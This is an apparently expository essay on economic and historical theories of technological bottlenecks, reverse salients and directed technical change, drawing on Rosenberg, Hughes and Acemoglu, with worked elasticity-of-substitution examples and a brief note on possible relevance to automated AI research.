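# Technological Imbalances, Focusing Devices and Reverse Salients: Do Bottlenecks Direct Invention?

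## What a lagging component is and what the theory claims

Most technologies combine parts that have to work together, such as the amplifier and loudspeaker in a sound system or the engine and brakes in a car. The parts rarely improve at the same pace, and a part that falls behind limits what the others can do. The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, argued that engineers also learn from these lags what to work on next. The historian Thomas Hughes reached a similar view in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification. If they were right, much technical progress consists of fixing one weak part after another, as each improvement exposes the next weak part.

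The idea also bears on artificial intelligence research, which depends on several inputs at once, including ideas, computing power and data. If AI systems take over much of that research, they might turn their efforts to whichever input is scarcest, and might then end the scarcity sooner. Writers on AI have already borrowed the vocabulary. *The Shape of AI*, a 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, is subtitled "Jaggedness, Bottlenecks and Salients".

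Rosenberg's simplest example, for which he cited Albert Hirschman and Charles Lindblom, is a hi-fi system with a good amplifier and a poor loudspeaker. The listener hears only what the loudspeaker can reproduce, so the benefit of the good amplifier is lost. Spending money on an even better amplifier would be a waste, but spending it on the loudspeaker would improve the sound immediately, and by more than if the amplifier were also poor.

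His example of engines and brakes is slightly different. A car with a powerful engine and weak brakes can still reach a high speed, but the driver cannot safely use it. A lagging component can therefore limit safety, cost or reliability as well as output.

### Bottlenecks, imbalances, focusing devices and reverse salients

A *bottleneck* is the part or input that currently limits the output of the whole. The word describes only this present state, not how it arose or whether anyone is trying to change it.

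Rosenberg uses the term *technological imbalance* for unequal capacity between parts that must work together. In the early 1890s bicycle makers began to shape the outside of wheel hubs with a forming tool, which worked faster than the conventional drills that bored the inside. They could not get the full gain from the new tool until they adopted the oil-tube drill, which carries oil through a channel to the cutting edge to cool it and clear away chips. Drilling was the bottleneck, and the mismatch between drilling and forming was the imbalance. The old drills became a problem only because shaping the outside of the hub had become faster.

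A *focusing device* is anything that points inventors to one specific problem. Rosenberg needed the concept because several theorists of his day had argued that a competitive firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care whether it saves labour or capital. If so, the profit motive explains why firms look for new techniques, but not where they look. An imbalance helps explain where, because it singles out one problem among many. Other events, such as strikes and lost sources of supply, can do the same. Rosenberg listed these alongside imbalances as what he called, after Hirschman, *inducement mechanisms* (forces that prompt a search for new techniques). An imbalance that catches an engineer's attention is therefore only one kind of focusing device.

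A *reverse salient* is a part of a growing technological system that has fallen behind and holds the system back. Hughes's term comes from military history. In the 1985 American Heritage interview *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he recalled a college instructor who used it for a deep German penetration of the French line at Verdun, which the French then concentrated on correcting. Hughes preferred the image to "bottleneck", which he found "too rigid, too simple". He thought technical change looked much more like a long, uneven front that advances in some places and falls back in others.

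Hughes said that a reverse salient has to be behind something, so an observer who examined one stretch of the line through a microscope would not see the lag. His examples included the short-lived filaments in Edison's electric lighting and, from around the time of the interview, the shortage of suitable software for the Apple Macintosh, a good machine.

Sometimes progress in one part makes another work less well. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, described what happened to the magnetic compass when shipbuilders replaced wooden hulls with iron ones and installed electric motors. The compass had worked well on wooden ships, but now it responded to the magnetism of the hull and the motors as well as to that of the earth. As naval guns gained range, small errors of direction also became large errors of aim. The American inventor Elmer Sperry and several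 others worked on the problem, and by the eve of the First World War they had introduced the gyrocompass, which magnetic fields do not disturb. Unlike the bicycle maker's drill, which stayed the same while the forming tool improved, the compass became less accurate because of changes that its makers had no part in.

The terms differ in two further ways. A technological imbalance, as Rosenberg used the phrase, lies between machines or processes, while a reverse salient may also be social. *Bibliometric study of the reverse salient concept* (Dedehayir, 2009) gives the example of mobile music in Japan and Korea, where two other researchers identified the institutions managing music copyright as the lagging part. Dedehayir also points out that a bottleneck needs no correction if the system's present output is good enough. A listener who is content with the sound of the hi-fi has a bottleneck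 in the loudspeaker but no reason to fix it. If the same listener later wants to fill a concert hall, the loudspeaker becomes a reverse salient, although it has not changed. Whether a part is a reverse salient therefore depends on somebody's goal, and people with different goals can disagree about it even when they agree on every measurement.

*The Social Construction*, a set of UMSL course notes on Hughes, describes a step between noticing a reverse salient and inventing something, in which people turn their attention to the lag and define it as a *critical problem*. "Our lamps fail too soon" might become "find a filament that lasts long enough to be worth selling". Hughes called an invention that corrects an existing system in this way *conservative*, and one that starts a new system *radical*. In the interview he added that radical inventions fail more often. They matter here because inventors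 sometimes cannot correct a lag within the old system. For example, a rival system eventually overcame the cost of sending direct current over long distances.

### Why a lag limits the whole

A lagging part holds back the others only to the extent that they cannot replace it. Economists measure how replaceable an input is with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ. When one input becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, a cost-minimizing producer uses relatively less of it, and σ is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes. If σ is large, one input easily replaces the other, but if σ is below 1, the inputs are *complements* and the scarcer one limits output.

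The usual formula assumes that σ is the same whatever the quantities. For two inputs X and Z, output Y is

Y = [a·X^ρ + (1 − a)·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight on X, between 0 and 1. Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights, a = 0.5. Then ρ = −1, and the formula reduces to

Y = 2/(1/X + 1/Z)

which is the harmonic mean of the two inputs. Let X be well ahead at 10 and let Z lag at 1. Output is 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82, far nearer to the lagging input than to the leading one. Doubling X to 20 raises output only to 1.90. Doubling Z to 2 raises it to 3.33. Even an unlimited supply of X would bring output to no more than 2, because the term 1/X can fall to zero but 1/Z stays where it is.

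The result depends heavily on σ, as the same inputs show when σ takes other values.

| σ | Output at X = 10, Z = 1 | X doubled | Z doubled | X unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 4.47 | 4.47 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 7.49 | 5.24 | no limit |

With σ close to 0, output equals the smaller input, as in a recipe with fixed proportions. At σ = 1, doubling either input helps equally. Above 1, doubling the more abundant input raises output more, and the lag hardly matters. The theory of bottlenecks therefore depends on the parts being complements, and whether they are is an empirical question for each pair of inputs. Measuring σ is harder than the formula makes it look, because real inputs may replace each other fairly well in small amounts and badly in large ones. An estimate of σ from modest changes can therefore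 mislead about drastic ones.

A chain of many tasks behaves in the same way. The economists Jones and Tonetti use the phrase "weak links" for an elasticity of substitution below 1 among tasks. In their model of automation, human labour improves slowly, and the tasks it still performs constrain output even after fast-improving machines have taken over most of the others. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives the example of the desktop computer. Its users have about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing.

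Correcting a lag in one component shifts it to another. If Z in the example rises from 1 to 20 while X stays at 10, output rises to 13.3 and X becomes the limiting input. This arithmetic explains why one repair leads to the next in Rosenberg's and Hughes's histories.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

This arithmetic doesn't show that anyone will work on the lagging part, or that they will succeed if they do. The theory of bottlenecks combines three claims, and each could be true while another is false.

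The *direction claim* is that people put more inventive effort into a lagging component than they would have if it had kept pace. The numbers above give a reason to expect this but don't guarantee it, because they cover the value of an improvement and not its cost. In the example, doubling Z adds 17.5 times as much output as doubling X, but if it costs 20 times as much, a sensible firm will keep improving X.

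The claim also becomes true by definition if a historian identifies a period's reverse salient by looking at what inventors worked on. A fair test needs a measure of the lag that does not depend on where inventors directed their effort.

The *relief claim* is that the effort a lag attracts removes the lag. Rosenberg recorded a case where this failed. Sixteenth-century armourers responded to better firearms with heavier armour, until a suit for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. The armourers applied plenty of skill, but it was not enough, and by the middle of the next century infantrymen commonly wore nothing stronger than a leather jerkin. Removing a lag can also involve less new invention than it seems to. The bicycle makers solved their problem largely by borrowing the oil-tube drill, which gunmakers had already used on gun barrels.

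Some firms may even prefer to keep the lag. Baldwin (2014), in *Bottlenecks, Modules and Dynamic Architectural Capabilities*, argues that the bottlenecks of a large technical system are where firms both create and capture value. A firm can earn a great deal by solving a bottleneck, but one that controls the scarce part can also profit greatly from its scarcity, and so has less reason to solve the bottleneck quickly.

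The *speed claim* is that more research, or better directed research, removes the lag sooner. This does not follow from the relief claim. Research may eventually remove a lag, but twice as many researchers may not remove it any faster if the slow steps are building a plant, running a long test or waiting for a discovery in another field. Rosenberg saw no systematic relation between the size of a stimulus and the size of the discovery that followed it, which is a reason to be cautious about any simple rule for converting effort into time saved. Of these claims, the speed claim matters most for automated AI research, because automation would mainly change the amount of research and how fast researchers could redirect it.

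### What kinds of evidence there are

Rosenberg warned that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", and one weakness of case histories is that historians tend to write about problems that somebody solved. His focusing devices called attention to problems whose solutions were "within the capacity of society at the time", so his cases were bound to look favourable to the relief claim. Case histories are better evidence on direction, since inventors often recorded why they took up a problem. The popularity of the vocabulary is also weak evidence for the theory. Dedehayir's survey of 97 journal articles found that citations of the reverse salient kept growing between 1983 and 2008, but that scholars could have applied the concept in more depth.

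Natural experiments, in which a war or an embargo suddenly makes an input scarce, are the best test of direction, because the scarcity arises for reasons unrelated to what inventors already wanted to do. Statistical studies of patents and firms can show whether the pattern is general, although a patent is a sign of effort and only sometimes of success. Performance records are evidence about relief. If processors outpace memory for decades, for example, the records show whether the gap closed, but not how hard anyone tried to close it. Economic models help work out the conditions, such as the value of σ, under which profit-seeking firms would turn to the scarce input, but they are not evidence of what happened. Evidence on speed is the hardest to find, because it requires either two similar lags to which people devoted very different amounts of research, or a single lag on which the research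 effort changed sharply for some reason other than the difficulty of the problem.

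## Rosenberg's argument from the history of machines

Rosenberg began by observing that industrial societies solve only the small fraction of solvable problems that somebody happens to formulate and pursue. He wanted to know why firms formulate one problem and not another. By the 1960s, several economists thought their field's earlier, simple answer was wrong.

### Why the profit motive was not enough

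John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that when one input becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Capital had grown faster than labour in Europe for centuries, which made labour relatively expensive, and Hicks thought this explained why so many inventions saved labour.

W. E. G. Salter objected in *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960) that a business wants to reduce its total costs, not its labour costs in particular. Suppose a firm spends £60 on labour and £40 on machinery for each batch of cloth, and a wage rise takes the labour bill to £80. An invention that cuts £10 from the machinery bill is still worth as much to the firm as one that cuts £10 from the wage bill. Other theorists added that in competitive equilibrium a firm hires each input until the last pound spent on it brings in a pound's worth of output, so no input is dearer than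 any other relative to the output it adds, however high its price.

Fellner (1962), in *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?*, set out the conditions for this result. A firm has no reason to prefer saving labour to saving capital if it can hire as much of either as it likes at the going price, and if both kinds of invention are equally hard to make. But if its own purchases push up the price of an input, or if it can get only a fixed ration, it has a reason to look for methods that use less of that input. Fellner thought firms met such shortages more often than economists believed. In a tight labour market, even a small firm has to pay extra to hire workers away from other employers. He also noted that a method once rejected as uneconomical can become worth using when labour grows scarcer, and that such methods will tend to save labour.

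Rosenberg quoted the main result, which he described as a feature of the purely competitive model, but did not discuss these exceptions. The exceptions fit two of his own inducements rather well, since a strike leaves a firm without labour at the wage it offers and a blockade rations a raw material.

The result troubled Rosenberg because it contradicted nineteenth-century inventors and employers, who had repeatedly said that expensive or rebellious labour led them to look for machines. He still considered profit the ultimate incentive, but thought it too general to explain why a firm worked on a particular problem in a particular year. Later economists, including Acemoglu (2002) in *Directed technical change*, proposed new reasons why profit-seeking innovators would favour one input over another, but Rosenberg looked for an answer in what firms do from day to day. Most managers need results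 fairly soon from the plant they already own, so they start with their current operations and work on whatever limits those operations most.

### Imbalances between machines

Rosenberg's fullest example is high-speed steel. A lathe turns metal against a cutting tool, which heats the tool's edge. Older tool steels softened above about 350°F, and this limited cutting speed. Frederick W. Taylor and his associates developed a steel alloyed with tungsten, vanadium and chromium that did not soften appreciably at temperatures up to 1,100°F. At the Paris Exposition of 1900 they demonstrated it in a powerful lathe, taking heavy cuts at 80 to 100 feet a minute. The previous maximum for heavy cuts in hard material had been 18 to 22 feet a minute.

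Ordinary lathes could not make use of the new steel because their frames could not withstand the stresses and their other components could not run fast enough. Over the next decade manufacturers redesigned nearly everything except the cutting tool. Beds and slides became heavier, feed mechanisms stronger and driving belts wider. The legs of big lathes grew shorter and finally disappeared as the beds came down to the floor. Gearboxes that the operator could shift with a lever replaced the cone pulley, a much cruder device for changing speed.

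The cutting tool then lagged behind again, because the new machines were so powerful that toolmakers often had to develop new tool shapes to use the machines' full capacity. Something similar had happened in milling, where the cutter rotates. A. L. De Leeuw of the Cincinnati Milling Machine Company found that cutters gave out well before the machines driving them reached full power. The company used his analysis to design a new cutter that removed 50% more metal per horsepower.

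High-speed steel is probably the best of these cases for the direction claim, because the lag can be measured by comparing the speed that the steel allowed with the speed that the lathe allowed, without looking at what lathe builders did next. But Rosenberg gives no figures for how much design work went into lathes before and after 1900, so it is hard to say how much of the later work the steel caused.

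One of his shorter examples, the bicycle hub with its slow drills, follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Another is the early Bessemer converter, a vessel for making steel. The heat wore out its bottom after one to three batches, and the converter then had to cool until a man could climb inside and repair the lining, while much of the expensive equipment around it stood idle. Alexander Holley eliminated this wait with a removable bottom.

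Henry Bessemer's search for a better way to make steel also began with an imbalance, by his own account. During the Crimean War he designed a gun that fired a heavy, elongated projectile, and after tests in France in December 1854 he concluded that ordinary cast iron was not strong enough for it. Within three weeks he applied for a patent on an improved metal, and this work eventually led to the Bessemer process. The dates are convincing, although the story comes from an autobiography published half a century later.

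Sometimes the part that lagged was the machinery that made the product. James Watt's steam engine needed a cylinder bored so accurately that the piston fitted closely, and no existing machine could bore one. His first engine had a cylinder of hammered tin, and he sealed the gaps with felt, paper and oiled rags. The engine became commercially practical only when John Wilkinson's boring mill could produce the cylinders. Rosenberg concluded from such cases that an imbalance is useful only where somebody can respond to it, and he thought a capable machine-building industry had been the key to successful industrialization. He mentioned only in passing the example that economic historians usually give, the flying shuttle and the yarn shortage it caused.

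### Strikes

Rosenberg treated strikes much like imbalances. An employer could save money in many places, but labour was the input most likely to stop at a moment that threatened the whole business.

The most famous case is the self-acting mule. A spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton on a moving carriage. Even after mills had steam power, skilled men still did part of the work of moving the carriage and winding the thread. When these spinners went on strike in 1824–25, a delegation of Manchester manufacturers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for help. He designed a mule whose carriage moved by itself, patented it in 1825, and took out a second patent in 1830.

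William Fairbairn's riveting machine had a similar origin. His boilermakers went on strike when he had many boilers on order, and after arguing with them in vain, he decided to do the work by machine. He patented the machine in 1837. By his account, two men and a boy could now fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had in a twelve-hour day. If the boy counts as a full worker, that is 3 hours of labour instead of 48. Fairbairn added that the riveting was stronger, and that within a year customers who knew of the machine-made boilers preferred them.

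Rosenberg thought that the "nuisance value" of strikes perhaps mattered more to these employers than wages, whereas Hicks might have said that they were responding to expensive labour. Even if strikes were rare, a single one could ruin an employer, who could not average the risk over many events as an insurer can. Wage records for cotton spinning support Rosenberg. Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, found that mule spinners' pay did not rise before the self-acting mule appeared, so the price change that Hicks's theory requires was missing.

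The engineer James Nasmyth's experience is harder to interpret. After the long engineers' strike of 1851, he introduced so many labour-saving tools that he cut his workforce of 1,500 by half, and his profits rose. If the tools were that profitable, he could have gained from them before the strike. This fits Rosenberg's view that firms overlook opportunities until something forces them to pay attention, but it is mostly evidence about adoption rather than invention. Samuel Smiles, the Victorian biographer of engineers, wrote that manufacturers refused to use several existing machines until strikes forced them to. When gunmakers went on strike, the British government bought machinery from the United States, which required no new invention.

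Much of this testimony comes from people who used it to support their own arguments. Andrew Ure told the story of the mule to teach workers that resistance was futile, and Karl Marx told it as an episode in a class war. They agreed on little else, so their agreement on the facts is somewhat reassuring. The historian Kristine Bruland returned to the subject in case studies published in 1982, which Aurich and Dittmar cite as narrative evidence that strikes drove invention. Aurich and Dittmar also list a wool-combing machine, which a writer in 1834 attributed to a strike by wool carders the year before.

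Aurich and Dittmar also tested the claim statistically by comparing English patents with more than 500 strike reports in *The Times* from 1790 to 1849, sorted by industry and year. Each additional report was associated with 1.2% more patents in the same industry, and in textiles with 2.3% more. The relationship barely changed when they allowed for each industry's wages and output, which suggests that strikes and patents didn't both increase just because trade was good.

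Parliament's repeal of the Combination Acts in 1824, which made trade unions legal, provided a further test. The sponsors of the repeal expected unions to fade away once the law stopped oppressing them, so Parliament is unlikely to have acted because it foresaw more strikes or more inventions. Union activity increased instead. After the repeal, each additional strike report in textiles was associated with a further 7.6% rise in textile patents. Inventors also turned towards tasks in which workers had not previously organized, as one would expect if employers wanted machines that they could run without union members.

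The response was largest among inventors who owned firms, built machines or had been apprentices, while a university education made no difference. After 1824, textile strikes were associated with more patents of above-median quality, and more strongly with patents in the top quarter, but not with those in the top 5%. Strikes seem to have produced much solid engineering but not more of the very best inventions, even though Marx called the self-acting mule the greatest invention of modern industry.

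Patents increased in the same years as strikes. Inventions normally take longer than that to develop, so some of the extra patents probably covered machines that inventors were already working on. Aurich and Dittmar quote a writer who gave much the same account in 1836, saying that ingenious men had been trying to mechanize for 24 years but tried hardest during a strike or the threat of one. This supports a modest version of the direction claim, in which a strike makes people work harder on a problem they already know about.

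### Lost supplies and other constraints

War has often cut manufacturers off from a material they depended on. During the First World War, the British blockade stopped Germany's imports of Chilean nitrates, and the Germans perfected a process for fixing nitrogen from the air. The war also cut off the United States from German dyes, and by its end the country had a substantial dye industry of its own. When Japan occupied the rubber-growing areas of southeast Asia early in the Second World War, the loss sped up the research that created the American synthetic rubber industry. Rosenberg also mentions the cotton famine of the American Civil War, and a peacetime case in which Japan's attempt to exploit its control of natural camphor prompted a search for a synthetic version.

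Rosenberg had a good explanation of why losing the supply of a material is such a strong inducement to invent. Inventors often hesitate because they do not know how many people will buy the result. When an established material disappears, they know how large the market is, and the sudden rise in price shows how badly customers want a substitute.

But Hicks's theory also requires a rise in price, so these cases cannot show that the focusing effect matters separately from the price. Pelaez (2012), in *Apresentação*, an introduction to a reprint of Rosenberg's paper, suggests that prices may be an effect of technical change rather than its cause. That may be true over decades, but it does not help much with a blockade, where the shortage and the price rise arrive together. In these examples, war also led Germany to perfect nitrogen fixation and moved American rubber research forward, which is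 a smaller achievement than starting either from nothing.

Pelaez treats regulation as a separate inducement, while Rosenberg grouped it with lost supplies as another new constraint. A Swedish law against polluting streams forced pulp producers to find a use for their waste liquor, which later gave them an advantage over Canadian and American competitors. In the 1840s the British Admiralty restricted the form and size of a railway bridge over the Menai Straits to keep the channel clear for ships. The engineers had to invent a new kind of bridge, and in doing so they learned a great deal about the strength of iron beams and plates. But Rosenberg called it nonsense to say that new constraints are good for you. He claimed only that they have sometimes proved beneficial, and he did not think anyone understood creativity or social systems well enough to say when constraints would help.

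### Overshooting, threats and "bottleneck analysis"

The Menai bridge is also an example of what Rosenberg called overshooting, where a solution goes well beyond what the problem required. Engineers applied what they had learned about iron to cranes, ships and tall buildings. The grinding machine is another example. It had only finished parts shaped elsewhere, but after artificial abrasives set off a series of corrections, it did heavy production work for the car industry.

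Overshooting helps explain why the process keeps going. If engineers improved a lagging part only until it matched the others, the imbalance would disappear and so would the inducement. If they improve it beyond that point, another part starts to lag, as cutting tools did once lathes had been rebuilt.

Rosenberg suggested, more tentatively, that threats focus attention better than opportunities do. A firm may look for new methods only when its profits fall below an acceptable minimum, and people may respond more decisively to a loss than to a possible gain. Fires at sea almost always led to a rush of patent applications for devices meant to prevent them. The evidence for this idea is weaker than for the rest of the paper. A collection of successful inventions would leave out firms that faced a threat and failed to invent a way out of it. His best-documented case, high-speed steel, was also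 an opportunity rather than a threat, since existing lathes worked no worse in 1901 than they had in 1899.

Rosenberg ended by proposing that economists might be able to build a theory of technical change around a "bottleneck analysis" of the firm. In all his cases, firms had persistently attacked what they regarded as the most restrictive constraint on their operations, though managers can be wrong about which constraint that is. He also thought that daily problems tend to crowd out planning. If so, firms will pay more attention to a bottleneck that interrupts work every afternoon than to one that will matter in ten years.

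This proposal is closer to price theory than it appears. Hayami and Ruttan (1971), in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*, report C. Peter Timmer's observation that Rosenberg's constraints are the "dual" of prices. The term comes from linear programming, a mathematical method for getting the most out of limited capacities. Each capacity has an implied price, equal to what one more unit of it would add to profit. Suppose a workshop can shape 30 wheel hubs an hour but drill only 10, and earns a dollar on each finished hub. An extra hour of drilling would add 10 dollars to profit, while an extra hour of shaping would add nothing. Neither figure is a market price, so Rosenberg was right that market prices alone would not have led the firm to improve its drills. But if the firm knew the implied prices, profit alone would be enough reason to start with the drills, provided that better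 ones were not too hard to develop.

### Where the inducements failed

Rosenberg described his paper as a reconnaissance mission. He limited the argument to solvable problems, but two of his footnotes discuss cases where the inducement was present but the response was late or inadequate.

Rosenberg asks why imbalances seemed to matter much less in farming than in industry. A factory engineer who noticed a problem often had the training to solve it. A farmer could see that a crop was failing or that the soil was exhausted, but could not be expected to know genetics or soil chemistry. Many agricultural problems therefore had to wait for land-grant colleges and specialized professions. One exception was the mechanical reaper, which met the obvious need to bring in the wheat within a few days, before it spoiled.

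Hayami and Ruttan describe how institutions can make up for the missing skill. When land or labour becomes more expensive, farmers press public research stations for methods that save it. The scientists don't need to follow prices themselves; they respond because they gain money or prestige from solving problems that matter. Hayami and Ruttan think this works best where farmers are well organized and research is decentralized, as in the United States. Between 1880 and 1960, American agriculture concentrated first on machinery, which saved scarce labour, while Japan, where land was scarce, developed higher-yielding crop varieties. Hayami and Ruttan's statistics cover the inputs farmers used rather than the research scientists did, so they are only indirect evidence about the direction of invention. They do suggest that a lag can attract research even when the people who suffer from it cannot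 do the research.

The other footnote is about sixteenth-century armourers, who lost their contest with firearms because a man could not carry enough metal to stop a bullet. Naval architects faced a similar problem after the 1850s, when rifled guns became much more powerful, but the outcome was different. By 1881 HMS *Inflexible* had armour 24 inches thick in places. No ship could carry that weight along its whole length, so naval architects gathered the vital parts into a heavily armoured "citadel" and gave the rest less protection. In both cases skilled people worked hard to help armour catch up with guns, but only the naval architects could rearrange what they were trying to protect.

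## Economic models of which input innovation will favour

A workshop short of drilling time has a good reason to improve its drills first. Salter's objection, however, concerned a firm that can buy as much of each input as it likes at the going price. Economists have since found conditions under which profit steers invention towards a scarce input even in this case, and they call the theory *directed technical change*. In *Localized and Biased Technologies*, Acemoglu (2014) traces its modern form to papers that he and Michael Kiley published in 1998 and 1999, and explains why earlier attempts had failed.

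The main earlier attempt, by Charles Kennedy in 1964, started from each input's share of total cost. The cloth maker's wage bill rises from £60 to £80, while machinery still costs £40. Salter was right that saving £10 on either is worth £10. But research often produces percentage improvements, and a 1% cut in the labour needed now saves 80 pence instead of 60, while a 1% cut in machinery still saves 40. If the firm can trade progress on one input for progress on the other, it should favour saving labour more than it did before wages rose.

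Kennedy assumed that firms choose the mix of improvements that cuts costs fastest at the moment. Acemoglu objects that a profit-seeking firm would look further ahead, and that Kennedy's model breaks down if it does. Doubling the inputs doubles output, and doubling their productivity doubles it again, so a firm that controlled both and took prices as given would want to expand without limit. The newer models avoid this by splitting the two decisions between specialist companies, which invent and patent machines, and competitive firms, which buy them.

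### Price and market size

In the lecture slides *Directed Technological Change and Applications*, Acemoglu (2016) derives the main result step by step. The model economy has fixed amounts of two inputs, labour (L) and a second input (Z). Producers use each input, with machines that work only with that input, to make a separate intermediate good. The final product combines the two goods. An input becomes more productive as inventors create more types of machine for it. N_L and N_Z are the numbers of machine types for L and Z.

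Scarcity of an input affects an inventor's profit in two opposite ways. Goods made with the scarce input are expensive, so their producers will pay more for a machine that helps to make them. Acemoglu calls this the *price effect*. But the inventor also sells fewer machines, because there is less of the input to use them with. This is the *market-size effect*. Acemoglu cites evidence that energy prices influenced the design of air conditioners, which supports the price effect, and that drug companies developed more drugs for growing groups of patients, which supports the market-size effect.

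The value of a new Z machine relative to a new L machine is

V_Z/V_L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L)

where p_Z and p_L are the prices of the two intermediate goods and β is the weight of the input, as opposed to its machines, in making its good. The first term is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect. Prices in turn depend on how much of each good producers make. If the two goods matter equally to the final product, substituting for the prices gives

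V_Z/V_L = (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Here σ is again the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. When σ is below 1, the last exponent is negative, so a shortage of Z makes Z machines more valuable, whereas a shortage makes them less valuable when σ is above 1. Because of the other term, each further Z machine is worth less than the one before, which stops inventors from working on Z alone forever.

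Research settles down when a pound spent on either kind of machine earns the same. If both kinds are equally easy to invent, this happens at

N_Z/N_L = (Z/L)^(σ − 1)

Suppose that L is 10, Z is 1, and each input starts with the same number of machine types.

| σ | Price effect | Market-size effect | Initial value of a Z machine relative to an L machine | Final N_Z/N_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 100 | × 0.1 | 10 | 3.16 |
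| 1 | × 10 | × 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | × 3.16 | × 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

In every row, the market for Z machines is a tenth the size of the market for L machines, but how much more producers will pay for Z machines depends on σ. At σ = 0.5, they will pay so much more that inventors work only on Z until it has 3.16 times as many machine types as L, then divide their effort between the two. At σ = 2, inventors work on L instead, and Z falls further behind.

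When the inputs are complements, the direction claim therefore follows from profit-seeking, but the relief claim follows only in part. At σ = 0.5, Z begins with a tenth of the quantity of L and ends with 3.16 times L's productivity, so the ratio of L to Z in effective quantities falls from 10 to about 3. The gap doesn't close because Z's goods become cheaper as Z becomes more productive, and eventually their price no longer makes up for the small market.

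The gap may not narrow at all if Z is hard to improve. The full formula includes a factor η^σ, where η is the number of new types of Z machine that a pound of research produces, relative to L machines. If η is 0.1 and σ is 0.5, the final ratio of Z to L machine types is 1 instead of 3.16. The original gap of 10 to 1 then remains, even though inventors spend ten times as much on Z as on L. They spend more on Z because they add both kinds of machine at the same rate, and each new type of Z machine costs ten times as much to invent.

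High costs can also delay the response without preventing it. In the earlier example, with X at 10 and Z at 1, a firm did better to improve X if doubling Z cost 20 times as much as doubling X. But once X reaches 12, doubling Z adds 21 times as much output as doubling X, and the firm should switch to improving Z.

### Augmenting an input and being biased towards it

An invention *augments* an input if it has the same effect as having more of that input. It is *biased* towards an input if it raises the value of an extra unit of that input relative to an extra unit of the other. When σ is below 1, an invention that augments one input is biased towards the other.

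The workshop that could shape 30 wheel hubs an hour but drill only 10 shows why. If it buys a drill that bores 40 an hour, the value of an extra hour of drilling falls from 10 dollars to nothing, while the value of an extra hour of shaping rises from nothing to 30 dollars. The new drill therefore augments drilling but is biased towards shaping.

The same happens less drastically in Acemoglu's model. At σ = 0.5, a unit of Z earns 100 times as much as a unit of L before innovation responds to the shortage, and about 32 times as much afterwards. At σ = 2, it earns about 3 times as much before and the same amount afterwards. In both cases the new technology is biased against the scarcer input, even though at σ = 0.5 inventors concentrated on that input. In *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, Acemoglu (2007) proves a much more general version, in which technology becomes biased towards whichever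 input grows more abundant.

The direction claim is about where inventors put their effort, so this theorem does not refute it. The theorem does make Hicks's original statement ambiguous. As Acemoglu reads it, Hicks was wrong if he meant that technology becomes biased towards an input that has become expensive, but if he meant that technology augments that input, he was right when σ is below 1. The distinction also matters to owners of the scarce input, because successful research makes that input less valuable relative to the other.

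Inventors sometimes seem to have favoured the more abundant input. In the United States the supply of skilled workers rose for decades, and from the late 1970s their pay advantage over other workers rose as well. In the simple version of the model, a greater supply of skilled workers can raise their relative pay if σ is above 2, because the larger market for technologies they use attracts enough innovation to outweigh the downward effect of supply on pay. Acemoglu suggests that the same market effect favoured unskilled workers in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, when they became more numerous and interchangeable parts began to replace skilled craftsmen. This change started in firearms and eventually reached bicycles, two of the industries from which Rosenberg took his examples of imbalance. But both explanations came after the events, and other causes could have produced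 the same patterns.

### How far this answers Salter

Salter's argument holds for a firm that buys machines, but not for a company that invents them and sells them to many firms, because the inventing company's profit depends on both the price and the quantity of the input its machines work with. Scarcity can therefore steer invention even if no firm cares about labour costs in particular.

Whether invention turns towards the scarce input depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, and most of the estimates that recent papers cite are below 1. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites 0.5 to 0.7 for capital and labour in the United States, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite 0.4 to 0.5. For the materials and parts that industries buy from one another, *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) reports an estimate below 0.2, which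 is close to fixed proportions. That estimate is for the short run. Over several years, firms can redesign products and find other suppliers, so the incentive to work on a scarce input may weaken while the research is under way.

The theory is less useful for Rosenberg's own question. It can explain why an economy with expensive labour gets labour-saving machines, but not why lathe builders in 1905 were working on gearboxes. In the algebra, L and Z could stand for a lathe's frame and its cutting tool, but each would then need its own market, with prices that inventors could see. The theory also fits the self-acting mule badly, because without a rise in spinners' pay there was no price effect.

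Inventors must also be able to collect their reward. Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled a world in which rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy the results without enforcing patents. Inventors earn nothing from the poor countries, so they design machines for the skilled workers who are plentiful in the rich ones. The poor countries therefore get technology that relies on skilled workers, whom they lack. In the model, the income gap between the two groups would be smaller if inventors designed for the world's average mix of skills. Private inventors may therefore do no research on a shortage if they cannot charge for relieving it, which is one reason why the public research stations in Hayami and Ruttan's account mattered.

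A rival theory predicts the opposite of the direction claim. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz noted in 1969 that people often improve a technique by using it. If progress comes mainly from practice, the input in heaviest use improves most and the scarce one falls further behind. Acemoglu finds this unsatisfactory as a general account because companies spend so much on deliberate research. The answer probably differs between technologies, with an imbalance more likely to correct itself where progress comes from research than from practice.

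### When components have to change together

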